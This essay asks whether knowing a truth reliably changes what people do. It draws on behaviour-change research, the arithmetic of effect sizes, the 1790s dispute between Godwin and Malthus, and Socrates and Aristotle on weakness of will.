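# Whether Knowing a Truth Reliably Changes Conduct

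## What has to happen for a truth to change what someone does?

Many smokers can accurately describe what smoking does to the lungs and heart, and they keep smoking. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how far knowing a truth governs a person's conduct, meaning what the person does rather than what they say they do or would do. In the 1790s the English writer William Godwin argued that a truth properly explained and understood must govern action, and Thomas Malthus replied that people often act against what they are convinced is true. Psychologists, economists and public-health researchers have since tested parts of that dispute in experiments. More recently, researchers have begun to compare language models' stated values with their choices.

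### The steps between a truth and an act

For a truth to change what someone does, at least eight things have to happen: the person has to encounter the claim, understand it, believe it, have it in mind at the moment of choice, give it weight against other motives, form an intention, carry it out, and keep up the new behavior. A smoker who fails at any of these steps is still smoking, so an observer can't tell from the result which step failed.

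A person first has to encounter the claim, since a leaflet that nobody picks up cannot change what anyone does. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, an article about brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, notes that communication research easily overlooks this step because researchers generally give people the message directly. The person then has to understand the claim, and that understanding can be partial. A smoker may understand that cigarettes are bad for the lungs without having any idea how large the risk is.

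How strongly someone believes a truth can affect what they do. The National Academies' *Theory*, a chapter on behaviour change from the American scientific advisory body, gives "My smoking is harmful to my health" as an example of a belief that campaigns gain little by trying to change, since smokers already widely hold it. But it adds that someone who thinks harm "quite likely" may behave differently from someone who thinks it "extremely likely", so a campaign can sometimes gain by strengthening a belief that people already have.

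A belief also has to come to mind when someone is deciding what to do. The smoker who recited the risks to a nurse on Monday may not think of them on Friday night, when a friend offers a cigarette. Psychologists call making a belief more accessible "priming", and the National Academies chapter treats it as a separate way to change behaviour that need not teach anyone anything new.

Then the belief has to affect the decision. The smoker weighs it, however briefly, against craving, habit and company. But rival motives are not the only obstacle. In *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, Briñol and Petty (2015) argue that an attitude (a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something) guides behaviour only if people also think it correct or feel good about it, and that they mentally discard attitudes that fail this check. A smoker who has a low opinion of smoking but doesn't quite trust that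 opinion may therefore not act on it.

Psychologists use "intention" to mean a person's own estimate of how likely they are to do something. According to the National Academies chapter, a person with a strong intention, the necessary skills and no barriers in the way will very probably act. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as a barrier. A smoker who relapses because of craving is an exception only if craving is treated as another motive rather than a barrier. The last step is to keep up the new behavior, and a smoker who stops for just a weekend has completed every step except that one.

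Psychologists have drawn up longer lists. In the best known, the social psychologist William McGuire broke the effect of a persuasive message into twelve steps. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises them, from exposure to the message to the new position becoming part of the person's habits. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* sorts the twelve into five steps of reception, which end with acquiring the knowledge, and seven of yielding, which begin with a change of attitude. That change, which is what people usually mean by persuasion, is therefore followed by six more steps.

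The same structure appears among trained experts. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the route from medical research to patient care as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps. The doctor must be aware of the research, accept that it should change practice, apply it to the right patients, feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to prescribe it; the patient must then agree to the treatment and stick to it. Because the last two steps depend on the patient, even a doctor who acts on everything she knows may see no change in anyone's health.

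The steps in these lists are better read as conditions that a truth has to meet to change conduct than as a strict sequence. People sometimes act first and form an opinion afterwards, as when someone buys an unfamiliar brand on a whim and then decides that it is good. The National Academies chapter also allows that behaviour can affect beliefs in turn. Conduct may also change for other reasons, without the truth playing a part.

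An invented example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a health service tells 1,000 people something true and useful, and 80% of them take it in, which leaves 800. Of those, 70% believe it, which leaves 560. Half of the believers take it into account when they choose, which leaves 280, and half of those act on it. That makes 140 people, or 14% of those who were told.

Every stage in the example keeps at least half of the people who reach it, but only 14% of the audience ends up acting. The Communication Initiative compares a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link. If anything, this understates the loss, because people drop out at every stage and not only at the weakest one. Even if all 800 who took the message in had believed it, only 200 would have acted, instead of 140. The example also leaves out the final step, which is keeping up the new behaviour. If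 half of the 140 lapse within a year, 70 remain. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning document for an American public-health campaign, applied McGuire's steps in this way. The campaign's strategists expected to lose a percentage of the audience at each stage and adjusted the size of the effect they hoped for accordingly.

### Can, usually does, must

People who disagree about whether knowledge changes conduct are often answering different questions. One question is whether it *can*, and a single smoker who reads the evidence and quits for good because of it is enough to show that it can. Another is whether it *usually does*, which depends on rates, and these may well differ between a fact about a tax deadline and a fact about diet. A third is whether it *must*. Even a high rate wouldn't prove this, since one genuine exception is enough to refute it.

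Of the 860 people in the invented example who did not act, 440 either never took the message in or never believed it. Someone who thinks that knowledge must govern conduct can ignore them, since they did not have the knowledge. The other 420, who believed the message and did nothing, are harder for that view to explain, so the dispute over "must" is about them.

A defender of "must" could reply that perhaps the 420 only said they agreed. Saying that a claim is true, in a conversation or on a questionnaire, is *stated agreement*, and it takes little effort. *Conviction* is settled acceptance of a claim by someone who has understood the grounds for it, and few of the 420 may have had it. This is surely right for some of them, but it is risky to assume it for all of them. If the only sign that a person lacked conviction is that they failed to act, then no observation could count against "must",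 and it is no longer a claim about how people behave. For a fair test, the researcher has to measure conviction before the act and without reference to it.

### Measuring the steps

Researchers measure the early steps mostly by asking people whether they remember a message and testing their understanding with true-or-false questions. The word "knowledge" can mislead here. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa), a review of what predicts and changes behaviour, defines knowledge as a collection of facts that a person typically holds with certainty, even though some may be wrong, and belief as a judgement of probability. Philosophers would not say that anyone *knows* a falsehood, so the psychologists' "knowledge" is broader than the kind Godwin had in mind.

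The act needs a definition too. The National Academies chapter specifies a behaviour by its action, target, context and time, so getting a mammogram in the next three months is a different behaviour from getting one in the next two weeks. Walking for 20 minutes three times a week is a behaviour that a person either does or does not do, while "exercise" is a category. A study that tests general knowledge of lung disease and then counts cigarettes smoked this Friday may find a weak link simply because the two measures are about different things.

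Researchers can measure conduct through self-report, where people say what they did, or through observation, where someone watches, counts or consults a record. Self-report is easier to collect but less trustworthy when one answer is more respectable than the other. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Persuasive Space Graphics (PSG)*, an evaluation of designs that encourage schoolchildren to wash their hands, notes that because washing is a social norm, simply asking children whether they have done it is unlikely to get credible answers. For smoking, a breath test for carbon monoxide avoids part of the problem. Self-report is especially risky in a study of teaching, because a lesson on the dangers of smoking also teaches people which answer the researcher would like to hear, and so may change what they report without changing how much they smoke.

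Something similar applies to what people want. *Stated preferences* are what someone says they prefer, and *revealed preferences* are what their choices show them to prefer. If a smoker tells an interviewer that he would rather be a non-smoker, then buys a packet on the way home, his stated and revealed preferences conflict. A choice shows only what someone took from the options available, given their beliefs at the time. It doesn't show whether they endorsed the choice as they made it, so the purchase alone isn't enough reason to dismiss what the smoker said. If "what he prefers" just means "what he chooses", then it is true by definition that nobody acts against their preferences, however people actually behave.

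### Reading an effect size

This research often uses the correlation coefficient, *r*, which describes how closely two measures move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. If half of a population knows some fact and half performs some act, an *r* of 0.1 means that 55% of those who know the fact perform the act, compared with 45% of those who don't know it. With an *r* of 0.3, the figures are 65% and 35%.

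The second number, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 cigarettes a day, and smokers who read a leaflet average 2 fewer a day than smokers who did not, *d* is 0.2.

The *odds ratio* is suited to acts that people either do or don't do. The odds are the number who act divided by the number who do not, so a rate of 50% has odds of 1 and a rate of 75% has odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds in a taught group divided by the odds in an untaught one. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means that the taught group acted less. If the odds ratio is 1.04 and 50% of the untaught group act, the odds in the taught group are 1.04, which is a rate of about 51% (1.04 divided by 2.04). Teaching has then led about one more person in every hundred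 to act.

An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of a behaviour, which nearly doubles the probability of a rare behaviour but has a smaller proportional effect on a common one. If 3% of the untaught group act, an odds ratio of 2 raises the rate to 5.8%. From 30% it goes to 46%, and from 50% to 67%. Albarracín and colleagues rightly say that the ratio's meaning depends on the starting rate, but they also describe an odds ratio of 2 as making the behaviour twice as likely, which is badly wrong for common behaviours.

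The review also sorts the three measures into bands. The table's last column adds the arithmetic for a behaviour that half of the untaught group already performs.

| Label | *d* | *r* | Odds ratio | A 50% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | below 0.2 | below 0.1 | below 1.44 | less than 59% |
| Small | 0.2–0.49 | 0.1–0.23 | 1.44–2.47 | 59–71% |
| Medium | 0.5–0.79 | 0.24–0.36 | 2.48–4.26 | 71–81% |
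| Large | 0.8 or more | 0.37 or more | 4.27 or more | 81% or more |

These labels are conventions and can mislead. A rise from 50% to 58% counts as "negligible", though in a city of a million adults it would mean 80,000 more people vaccinated. A rise from 5% to 13%, also eight points, has an odds ratio of about 2.8 and counts as "medium". Whether an effect is worth having depends on what it costs and what is at stake, and effect sizes don't measure either.

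### Why a correlation does not show that teaching works

A correlation between what people know or think and what they do does not show that teaching will change their conduct. If people who know more about money also save more, the saving may have come first, since people with savings have a reason to learn about interest rates. Or something else, such as income or schooling, may produce both the knowledge and the saving. Albarracín and colleagues raise a further possibility for attitudes, which is that people may rationalise, reporting opinions that fit what they already do.

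A *randomised experiment* deals with this by choosing at random who gets the lesson. The two groups are then about equal in income, schooling and prior interest, apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The comparison group also shows what would have happened without the lesson. If 50 out of 1,000 untaught people perform the act in the invented example, then the message accounts for about 90 of the 140 people who performed it after being taught.

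But researchers can randomly assign the lesson, not belief in it. The 90 extra people are 9% of the 1,000 who heard the message. If the message worked only by convincing people, and nobody in the untaught group already believed the claim, then they are 16% of the 560 whom it convinced. So a weak effect of teaching is compatible with a stronger effect of belief on those who came to believe. Researchers can't measure that effect simply by comparing believers with unbelievers in the taught group. People who believe a health warning may already differ from those who dismiss it, in caution or in trust of doctors, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

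## What did Godwin claim, and what did Malthus answer?

Godwin held that anyone who clearly understands why an act is right will always do it, for as long as they keep the reasons in mind. Much of his politics depended on this claim. A former minister who founded philosophical anarchism, he thought people would need less and less government as knowledge spread. If he was right, a reformer only has to find the most reasonable form of society and convince people of it. Godwin admitted that if truth did not fully determine people's choices, crowns, ribbons and titles might be the best means of guiding them.

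Godwin published *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice* in 1793 and substantially revised it twice. The argument that Malthus attacked is in Book I, chapter V of the third edition (dated 1798), titled "The Voluntary Actions of Men Originate in Their Opinions". No chapter of the first edition has that title. Malthus cited the third edition by page, and an 1842 reprint preserves its text.

The phrase "compound being", which Malthus adopted, also comes from this chapter. Godwin opens with his opponents' view that man is a compound of reasoning and sensation, that the two are always in conflict, and that sensation will sometimes prevail whatever the person is convinced of. Godwin had therefore already considered the objection Malthus raised, but Malthus thought he had failed to answer it.

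### From foresight to opinion

Godwin begins by separating voluntary from involuntary action. A man who bursts into tears unexpectedly, or while trying hard to hold them back, acts involuntarily. An action is voluntary when the person foresees some result and acts out of hope or fear of it. In Godwin's example, a man fills his glass with wine because he expects it to taste good, to cheer him up, or to show goodwill towards the company. Each of these expectations is a belief about consequences, so in filling the glass he has judged that drinking is good, or at least better than not drinking. Godwin concludes that voluntary actions always originate in opinions.

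The opinion behind an action may last only a moment. A drunkard may hate the idea of getting drunk beforehand and regret it afterwards, but Godwin says that when he decides to do it, he is clearly persuaded that he has the best of reasons. A murderer may make and unmake his plan fifty times in an hour, torn between fury and remorse, but when he finally acts, the advantages of the deed impress him most. Godwin's explanation is that one view of the matter so absorbs the person's attention that he forgets the considerations that usually decide him. These often come back as soon as the act is over.

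Habit is harder for Godwin to explain. If actions came from judgements, people should be able to say why they acted. But a man asked why he put on his clothes hesitates, and often gives a reason that had nothing to do with it. Godwin accepts this and adds a third class of action, the "imperfectly voluntary". A man who has gone to church since childhood goes partly for reasons that once convinced him but that he has forgotten, partly to keep his neighbours' good opinion, and partly because staying away would feel awkward. Godwin compares him to a student of geometry who trusts a theorem though he no longer remembers the proof. Godwin still counts the habit as partly voluntary, because it began in a judgement and a contrary motive could have stopped it.

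Godwin then says that perhaps no adult action is perfectly voluntary. This is a large concession, because on his account only a perfectly voluntary action flows entirely from judgement. His theory at best partly explains why a smoker lights a cigarette without thinking. He replies that people can make their most important decisions almost perfectly voluntary by reviewing their reasons, and that they ought to.

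### Reason against appetite

Godwin spends much of the chapter arguing that appetite need not corrupt the judgements behind voluntary acts. He says appetite moves people only by making them think something is desirable. He therefore treats a conflict between reason and appetite as one between two opinions, and expects the better founded opinion to win in the end.

Godwin also thinks that bodily pleasures are weaker than they look. He says hardly anyone would eagerly sit down to a splendid feast alone, because most of the attraction is the company. And if a man hears during sex that his father is dead, or just that someone has stolen his favourite horse, his desire vanishes. Godwin argues that if a mere proposition can overcome desire, justice and the happiness of others should be able to as well.

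But the example of the stolen horse doesn't fully support Godwin's claim, because the man already cares about the horse and the news brings a strong feeling of its own. A truth about the general good might not have the same effect on someone who cares little about it. Godwin recognizes part of this problem. He grants that the objects of appetite are definite and present, while general truths tend to be faint and easy to forget, but he answers that people can make their general ideas more precise and train their memories.

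Godwin's other evidence consists of stories of heroism. The Roman Mucius Scaevola let fire destroy his hand without flinching, and Archbishop Cranmer endured the same in England. Godwin argues that "what has been done may be done again". These stories, if true, show that conviction can defeat pain in some people, but Godwin needed to show that it must do so.

### The five propositions

From all this Godwin draws five propositions, which he admits are little more than different ways of stating the chapter's main point:

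1. Truth and sound reasoning, when someone communicates them adequately, always defeat error.
2. People are able to communicate them adequately.
3. Truth is omnipotent.
4. The vices and moral weakness of man are not invincible.
5. Man is perfectible.

Several of these claims are milder than they sound. By "perfectible" Godwin means capable of endless improvement, which he says rules out ever reaching perfection. "Adequately communicated" means that the listener clearly understands the truth, which may take many conversations. If a truth fails to get across, though, Godwin blames the speaker for not being sufficiently "laborious, patient and clear".

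Godwin also limits the omnipotence he claims for truth. Truth has this power only when accompanied by the evidence for it, and propositions that nobody can yet support with sufficient arguments are "not truths to us". The body also sets limits, as an instrument limits the notes that even the best player can get from it. Within those limits, Godwin says, whatever has convinced the understanding has an "undisputed empire" over conduct, "so long as it is present to the mind".

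Without that last condition, a single drunkard who knows better would refute Godwin. The condition lets Godwin reply that the drunkard wasn't thinking of what he knew when he drank. But a truth that affects conduct only when someone happens to think of it is not much use to a reformer, so Godwin adds that people can make good reasons "matter of habitual recollection". Anyone who has learned the reasons in that way, he says, will act on them "infallibly and uniformly".

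### Malthus's disturbing forces

Thomas Malthus was a clergyman and a fellow of a Cambridge college. *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) grew out of his discussions with his father about Godwin's opinions, and its main argument is that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Malthus replies to Godwin on reason and conduct in chapters 13 and 14 of the first edition. He accepts that a decision of the mind comes before every voluntary act, but denies that the decision has to agree with the person's convictions.

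Malthus compares Godwin to someone who calculates how fast a body falls in a vacuum and then insists that it will fall at the same speed through anything. Newton, he says, did not reason like that. The moon's path depends on the sun's pull as well as the earth's, and until astronomers had estimated such "disturbing forces", observation would have shown Newton's theory to be inaccurate. Malthus sees bodily desires as the disturbing forces in human beings.

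In this comparison, reason still has some force. The earth keeps pulling on the moon when the sun disturbs its orbit, so if the analogy holds, a conviction keeps influencing a person who acts against it. We would then have to measure how strong that influence is compared with hunger or a craving for drink. Malthus says that the desires act "very powerfully" but doesn't try to measure them.

Malthus's central claim is that hunger, the love of liquor and sexual desire drive people to acts that they know to be disastrous for society "even at the very time they commit them". He argues that the same people would immediately decide against the act if the craving went away, and that they condemn the same conduct in someone else. He concludes that a man's decision as a compound being, with bodily cravings as well as reason, can go against his conviction as a rational being.

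Asking people what they think of someone else's conduct improves on Godwin's procedure, because it gives evidence of their convictions without looking at whether they act on them. But it doesn't establish Malthus's claim that people act against a conviction even while they have it in mind. If a drinker condemns his neighbour's drunkenness on Tuesday, Godwin can reply that the drinker wasn't thinking about that judgment on Saturday night, with a glass in front of him. Malthus also treats the frequency of crime among people who "know better" as sufficient proof, but it doesn't refute someone who says those people had forgotten what they knew.

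Malthus's example has another gap, because the people in it know that their acts harm *society*. A selfish man can be certain of that and still think the drink is worth it to him. If so, he isn't acting against his own judgement when he drinks. Godwin would say that such a man hasn't clearly seen that the general good deserves to come first.

Malthus also runs together two ways in which desire could disturb a decision. It could change what the person thinks for a while, so that the third glass really does seem like a good idea. Or it could leave his opinion untouched and simply outweigh it. When Malthus writes that bodily desires modify people's opinions he is describing a change of opinion, and Godwin had already allowed for that. When he writes that people remain convinced at the very time they act, he is describing a conviction that desire outweighs, and Godwin thought that impossible.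 (Philosophers had disagreed about whether it is possible since antiquity.)

### What argument cannot convey, and what punishment is for

Malthus says that some truths cannot be conveyed by argument. His example is one that Godwin thought fundamental, that the pleasures of the intellect are better than those of the senses. Malthus is inclined to agree, but he says that arguing the point to a man who has hardly ever felt an intellectual pleasure would be like explaining colours to someone blind. However "laborious, patient, and clear" he is, in Godwin's phrase, he can report only that wise people have agreed on the point and that his own experience confirms it. If the man believes him out of respect, that is "credulity, and not conviction". The man will probably answer that he often falls asleep over a book, whereas an evening in lively company makes him feel alive. Malthus says that growing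 tired of pleasure might change the man's mind in a month, after forty years of argument had failed.

This is a good objection, and Godwin's definitions don't answer it. He could consistently say that a truth without sufficient evidence is "not a truth" to this man, but then people may be unable to learn a truth about how to live unless they have already lived that way. He could also say that education should give the man the missing experience. That may well be right, but Godwin would then be relying on experience for what he had said argument could do.

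Godwin and Malthus differ in the same way over punishment. Godwin had ridiculed the idea of correcting someone's opinions with blows. Malthus replies that punishment is meant to restrain people with dangerous habits and to deter others by example, not to change the offender's opinions. As evidence, he compares England, where murderers were pursued tirelessly, with Italy, where they could often escape to a sanctuary. He says the English came to feel such horror of murder that a man in a rage would throw down his knife for fear of being tempted to use it, while Italians detested murder less and committed it more often.

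The two countries differ in too many ways to show that certainty of punishment made the difference. Deterrence is also consistent with Godwin's theory of action, since a man who fears the gallows is acting on an opinion about consequences. But it suggests that changing the consequences may alter conduct where a better argument about the existing ones would not. The man who throws down his knife doesn't trust his conviction to last, so he acts on it while he still can, to make the act harder.

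### The dilemma over "adequately communicated"

In the next chapter of the *Essay*, Malthus treats Godwin's first three propositions as a single argument: truth always wins when adequately communicated, people can communicate it adequately, and so truth is omnipotent. The argument then depends on what "adequately communicated" means.

If communicating a truth adequately means producing a conviction strong enough to have the proper effect on conduct, then an adequately communicated truth changes conduct by definition. But there is no reason to think that anyone can always communicate truth that well, and Malthus denies that they can. If it means only convincing a person's reason, people can do that, at least for truths that can be demonstrated, but conduct need not follow. Truth is therefore not omnipotent on either meaning.

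Godwin's text favours the weaker meaning, since he says the listener has "distinctly apprehended" the truth. Malthus is a little unfair to him here. Godwin's first proposition is that truth defeats *error*, which is a matter of belief, and we can reasonably expect someone who distinctly apprehends a proof to drop the opposite belief. Any conclusion about conduct also requires the claim that people act on their opinions, which Godwin had argued for separately.

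Malthus also leaves out the possibility that communication might be adequate when it produces a conviction that comes to mind whenever it is relevant, which is close to what Godwin meant by "habitual recollection". Such a conviction takes more than understanding an argument once, but it doesn't govern conduct by definition. So the dilemma does not defeat every version of Godwin's position. To defend this version, though, Godwin has to show that people can keep a truth in mind when they need it, and that a truth they have in mind always governs what they do.

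### Opinion of the moment and settled opinion

Godwin's argument about the wine shows at most that some part of the man judged it good to fill his glass as he did so. Such an opinion can appear and vanish within a minute. Education produces settled opinions, such as the view that drunkenness ruins families. Godwin moves from "people act on their opinions" to "teach people the truth and they will act on it", but this follows only if the settled opinion is the one operating when a person acts, and he never quite shows that it is.

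Godwin's shift in the meaning of "opinion" is visible in his own sources. To explain what an opinion is, he quotes the philosopher Lord Shaftesbury, who says in the *Characteristics* that a man's real opinion is the one "most habitual to him". If a man thinks for six days of the week that he shouldn't get drunk, and gets drunk on the seventh, he has acted against his opinion by Shaftesbury's standard, but on it by the standard that Godwin applies to the drunkard.

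Even the drunkard's opinion at the moment he drinks is partly Godwin's guess. Godwin infers from the drinking that the man must have judged it best, without asking him what he thought. No observation could disprove a claim made this way, so a reformer can't use it to predict what teaching will achieve.

Lapses of attention explain a great deal. People often forget what they know just when it would be useful, and the astonishment Godwin describes, when someone looks back at what he has just done, is familiar. But Godwin's own account of temptation makes it hard to defend "must" this way. He thinks a man can probably enjoy a pleasure he habitually disapproves of only by *contriving* to forget the objections to it. Contriving is deliberate, so at some moment the man had the objections in mind and decided to push them out. His conviction was present at that moment and did not rule what he did.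 Godwin could answer that it had already begun to fade, but then he needs another lapse to explain the first one.

Godwin's claim about memory is also weaker than his conclusion. He says that a point someone was once deeply convinced of "will not easily be forgotten" when the time comes to act. That wording allows exceptions, which the phrase "infallibly and uniformly" in his conclusion rules out.

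Godwin makes one prediction that observation could refute. If the unwelcome thought intrudes despite a man's efforts to keep it out, he writes, the indulgence "instantly becomes impossible". Reminding people at the right moment should therefore always stop them. A smoker who reads the warning on the packet, agrees with it and lights a cigarette looks like a counterexample. Godwin could still say that the smoker had not perceived the truth clearly enough, but he would need evidence for that other than the smoking itself.

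Godwin is right that people usually act for reasons that seem good to them at the time, and that forgetting explains many of their failures. But he doesn't show that the truths they have understood will supply those reasons. Malthus is right that Godwin's argument leaves room for people to act against their convictions. He also makes a stronger claim, that people stay fully convinced while they do the opposite, and this rests on his confidence that everyone's experience confirms it.

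### Dice and carnations

Malthus's objections to the last two propositions concern people in general. Godwin had argued that the whole species could, in a different state of society, achieve what some individuals have. Malthus compares this to expecting to roll a hundred sixes in a row. He argues that if character comes from the impressions each person happens to receive, as Godwin believed, those impressions will combine in all sorts of ways and some of the results will be bad.

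Malthus anticipates the reply that people, unlike dice, can influence later outcomes, since a good person may make others better. He accepts this in part, but experience suggests to him that even the best example fails with most people when the temptation is strong, and that want will always create strong temptations. He concludes that human vices, "taken in the mass", are invincible. This conclusion is compatible with a great deal of improvement, and it leaves open whether any particular person can overcome their vices.

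Malthus answers the claim of perfectibility by distinguishing improvement without a limit from improvement whose limit nobody can identify. A florist can't say that his carnation is the finest possible, but he can be sure that he will never grow one as large as a cabbage. Godwin's "perpetual improvement" need not lead to anything extraordinary, since a society whose progress halved each century would improve forever without passing a certain level.

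### Godwin's change of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) quotes a private list Godwin wrote in 1800 of the three main errors in his book. One was inattention to the principle that "feeling, and not judgment, is the source of human actions". He called this error Sandemanianism, after Robert Sandeman, a strict Calvinist who taught that God saves or damns people solely according to whether their understanding judges rightly. Godwin's boyhood tutor had been a follower of Sandeman. A trace of Sandemanianism survives in chapter V of the book, where Godwin describes a Christian sect that made salvation depend on a belief "always present to the mind". He finds enormous absurdities in the sect's system but says its account of voluntary action agrees well enough with his own.

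Godwin credited his change of mind to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, which argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to the note, reading Hume led him to remove the error in the third edition. That edition came out before Malthus's *Essay*, so by Godwin's own account Malthus did not persuade him.

In the "Summary of Principles" at the front of the revised *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice and its Influence on Morals and Happiness*, Godwin writes that feelings direct voluntary actions and that reason "has no tendency to excite us to action". He says reason only compares feelings and ranks the things that excite them. Yet chapter V of the same text still claims that convincing a person's understanding gives a secure hold on their conduct.

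Feeling can be the source of action and knowing a truth can still reliably change conduct, if seeing that something is better always produces a stronger feeling for it. Godwin comes close to saying this in Chapter V, where he claims that showing people that a thing is truly good is enough to excite a passion for it. But if feeling is the source of action, that claim needs its own argument. Comparing two feelings doesn't create a third, and a truth may not move someone who doesn't care about its subject. Malthus's example of a man who falls asleep over his book is nearly the same case.

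Godwin published his reply a year later, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801). He declared his "unfeigned respect" for Malthus's *Essay* and observed that it mainly attacked the conclusions of his book, not its principles. This is true of the argument about population, but chapters 13 and 14 of the *Essay* attack a principle directly. Godwin also tried to explain why so many former friends of the French Revolution had turned against it, and remarked that arguments alone seldom change anyone's opinions. "Ninety-nine times in a hundred", he says, a person's creed grows out of temper and social feelings. This remark weakens the link between good arguments and belief, which comes before the link between judgement and action that the 1800 note had weakened.

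Godwin went on expecting days of greater virtue and justice, and he believed that people could someday submit to "the most obvious rules of prudence" and have fewer children. In 1820 he returned to the subject in *Of Population*, where he mostly disputes Malthus's facts. He argues, for example, that Sparta's citizens dwindled even though its laws encouraged marriage, and he goes through Swedish population tables and the history of emigration to America. He turns to the moral side of Malthus's work only in the last of the volume's six books, with one chapter on Malthus's assumptions about human nature.

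### Malthus's later editions

Malthus also revised his position. In the preface to the second edition, of 1803, he says that he now recognises a check on population that is neither vice nor misery, and that he has tried to soften some of the harshest conclusions of the 1798 edition. The new check was moral restraint, which meant putting off marriage until one could support a family, and living chastely in the meantime. The economist W. J. Ashley later reprinted parts of both editions as Malthus's *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions* (1894).

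Moral restraint matters to the dispute because it requires people to act on a truth against one of the strongest desires Malthus had named. Two chapters of the 1803 edition suggest that he was now counting on knowledge to change conduct. One is about how to correct prevailing opinions about population, and the other is about how knowing the main cause of poverty affects civil liberty. Neither would have much point if such knowledge left conduct unchanged. In the preface, he defends repeating himself by arguing that unfamiliar conclusions must be presented "at different times and on different occasions" to have any hope of convincing readers. Godwin had said much the same of truth in general.

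Malthus still disagreed with Godwin, however. In the same part of the book he proposes gradually abolishing the poor laws, the public relief of the time, so he did not mean to rely on teaching alone. He also did not withdraw his old objections. He explains that he left out some parts of the first edition because they did not suit the book's new plan, not because he thought them all of less value.

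In the sixth edition of Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1826), the chapter on Godwin relies on arithmetic and no longer contains the compound being or the five propositions. Malthus imagines the equal and benevolent England that Godwin wanted. Its population starts at 11 million and doubles every 25 years, while its food supply grows in each period by enough to feed another 11 million. After 50 years there are 44 million people and food for 33 million. After a century there would be 176 million people and food for 55 million, but benevolence would have given way to a struggle for food long before then.

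The calculation assumes that people who can see the crisis coming will go on marrying early and having children. If conviction ruled conduct, they would stop and the crisis would never arrive, so the calculation still depends on the disputed view of human nature. Malthus's imaginary citizens understand their danger and respond by changing the rules. Each man must provide for his own children, and bears the hardship and some of the disgrace if he can't. People would still act on consequences they foresee, as Godwin's theory requires, but those consequences would fall on them and their families instead of on society at large.

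## Can a person knowingly act against their own judgment?

Godwin thought nobody could act against a conviction while they had it in mind, but Malthus thought people did so all the time. Philosophers use the term *akrasia*, or weakness of will, for freely doing one thing while judging that another would be best. They have debated since Plato whether it ever happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) introduces the problem with three people. Julie picks one holiday although she knows another is cheaper. Jimmy eats chocolate mousse although he judges a bowl of dry cereal to be healthier. Neither choice is odd, because cost and health are each only one consideration, and both think their choice is better overall. Joseph, however, does one thing although he is convinced that another is better all things considered, and many people will doubt that he really is.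 Malthus needed an example like Joseph to refute Godwin, but his drinker, who knows that his drinking harms society, may be like Jimmy.

### Socrates and the art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about. He believes that anyone who has learned what is good and bad will act on that knowledge. He therefore needs another explanation for the common excuse that someone knew better but was overcome by pleasure.

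Socrates begins by asking why people call heavy drinking bad. He says they object only to the disease and poverty that come later, which are painful, and not to the pleasure itself. People also call surgery and military service good, although they hurt, because health and safety follow. Socrates concludes that people have no measure of good and bad except pleasure and pain, so "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing. He then swaps the names, so that "he did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew was bad because good overcame him", which sounds ridiculous. It can only mean that the man accepted a larger evil for a smaller good, and Socrates thinks nobody would do that knowingly.

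Plato's Socrates argues that a man who is overcome by pleasure must have misjudged the sizes of the pleasures and pains involved. He thinks they look bigger when they are near, as objects do. Suppose that an evening's drinking brings 10 units of pleasure and 30 units of pain the next day. If the drinker estimates the pain at only 8 because it is distant, he drinks. He lacks an art of measurement, and Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree". Socrates adds that nobody willingly pursues what he merely *thinks* is bad, so the conclusion covers beliefs as well as knowledge.

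Socrates' swap of "good" for "pleasure" depends on a single scale of value. Wilburn (2016), in *Plato's Protagoras the Hedonist*, calls Socrates' use of hedonism puzzling, and scholars disagree about whether Socrates believed it. Someone who values loyalty for its own sake can say without absurdity that pleasure overcame his loyalty.

Socrates' argument has a gap even if pleasure is the only good. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. Similarly, a drinker could calculate correctly that tomorrow's pain is larger and still feel the pull of tonight's pleasure more strongly. Socrates says that measurement would stop the false appearance from influencing what people do, but this assumes that people follow their calculations over conflicting feelings, which is what he needed to prove.

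### Aristotle on having knowledge and using it

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' theory "evidently conflicts with experience". A man who gives in to temptation does not think the act good until he feels the passion. Aristotle also rejects the suggestion that people act only against opinions and never against knowledge, because some people hold their opinions as firmly as others hold what they know.

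Aristotle's solution is that "knowing" something can mean either having the knowledge or using it. It would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not against knowledge he has and isn't using. A person may also use only part of what he knows. He may know that dry food is good for people, and that food of a certain kind is dry, without noticing that the food in front of him is of that kind, so his general knowledge doesn't affect what he eats.

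According to Aristotle, passion can interfere with knowledge more deeply, because anger and sexual desire change the body and put a person in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness. The person can still say the right words, just as drunk people recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles and beginners repeat phrases they don't yet understand. People have the knowledge fully only when its meaning has become ingrained, which takes time. This is a good reason not to treat stated agreement as proof of conviction.

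Aristotle also describes what happens at the moment of temptation. A man has a general rule against tasting something, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant, sees that this thing is sweet, and has an appetite for it. He eats it despite the rule because appetite can move the body. Aristotle concedes much to Socrates, since he says that passion overpowers only the man's perception of the particular case, not his knowledge in the strict sense.

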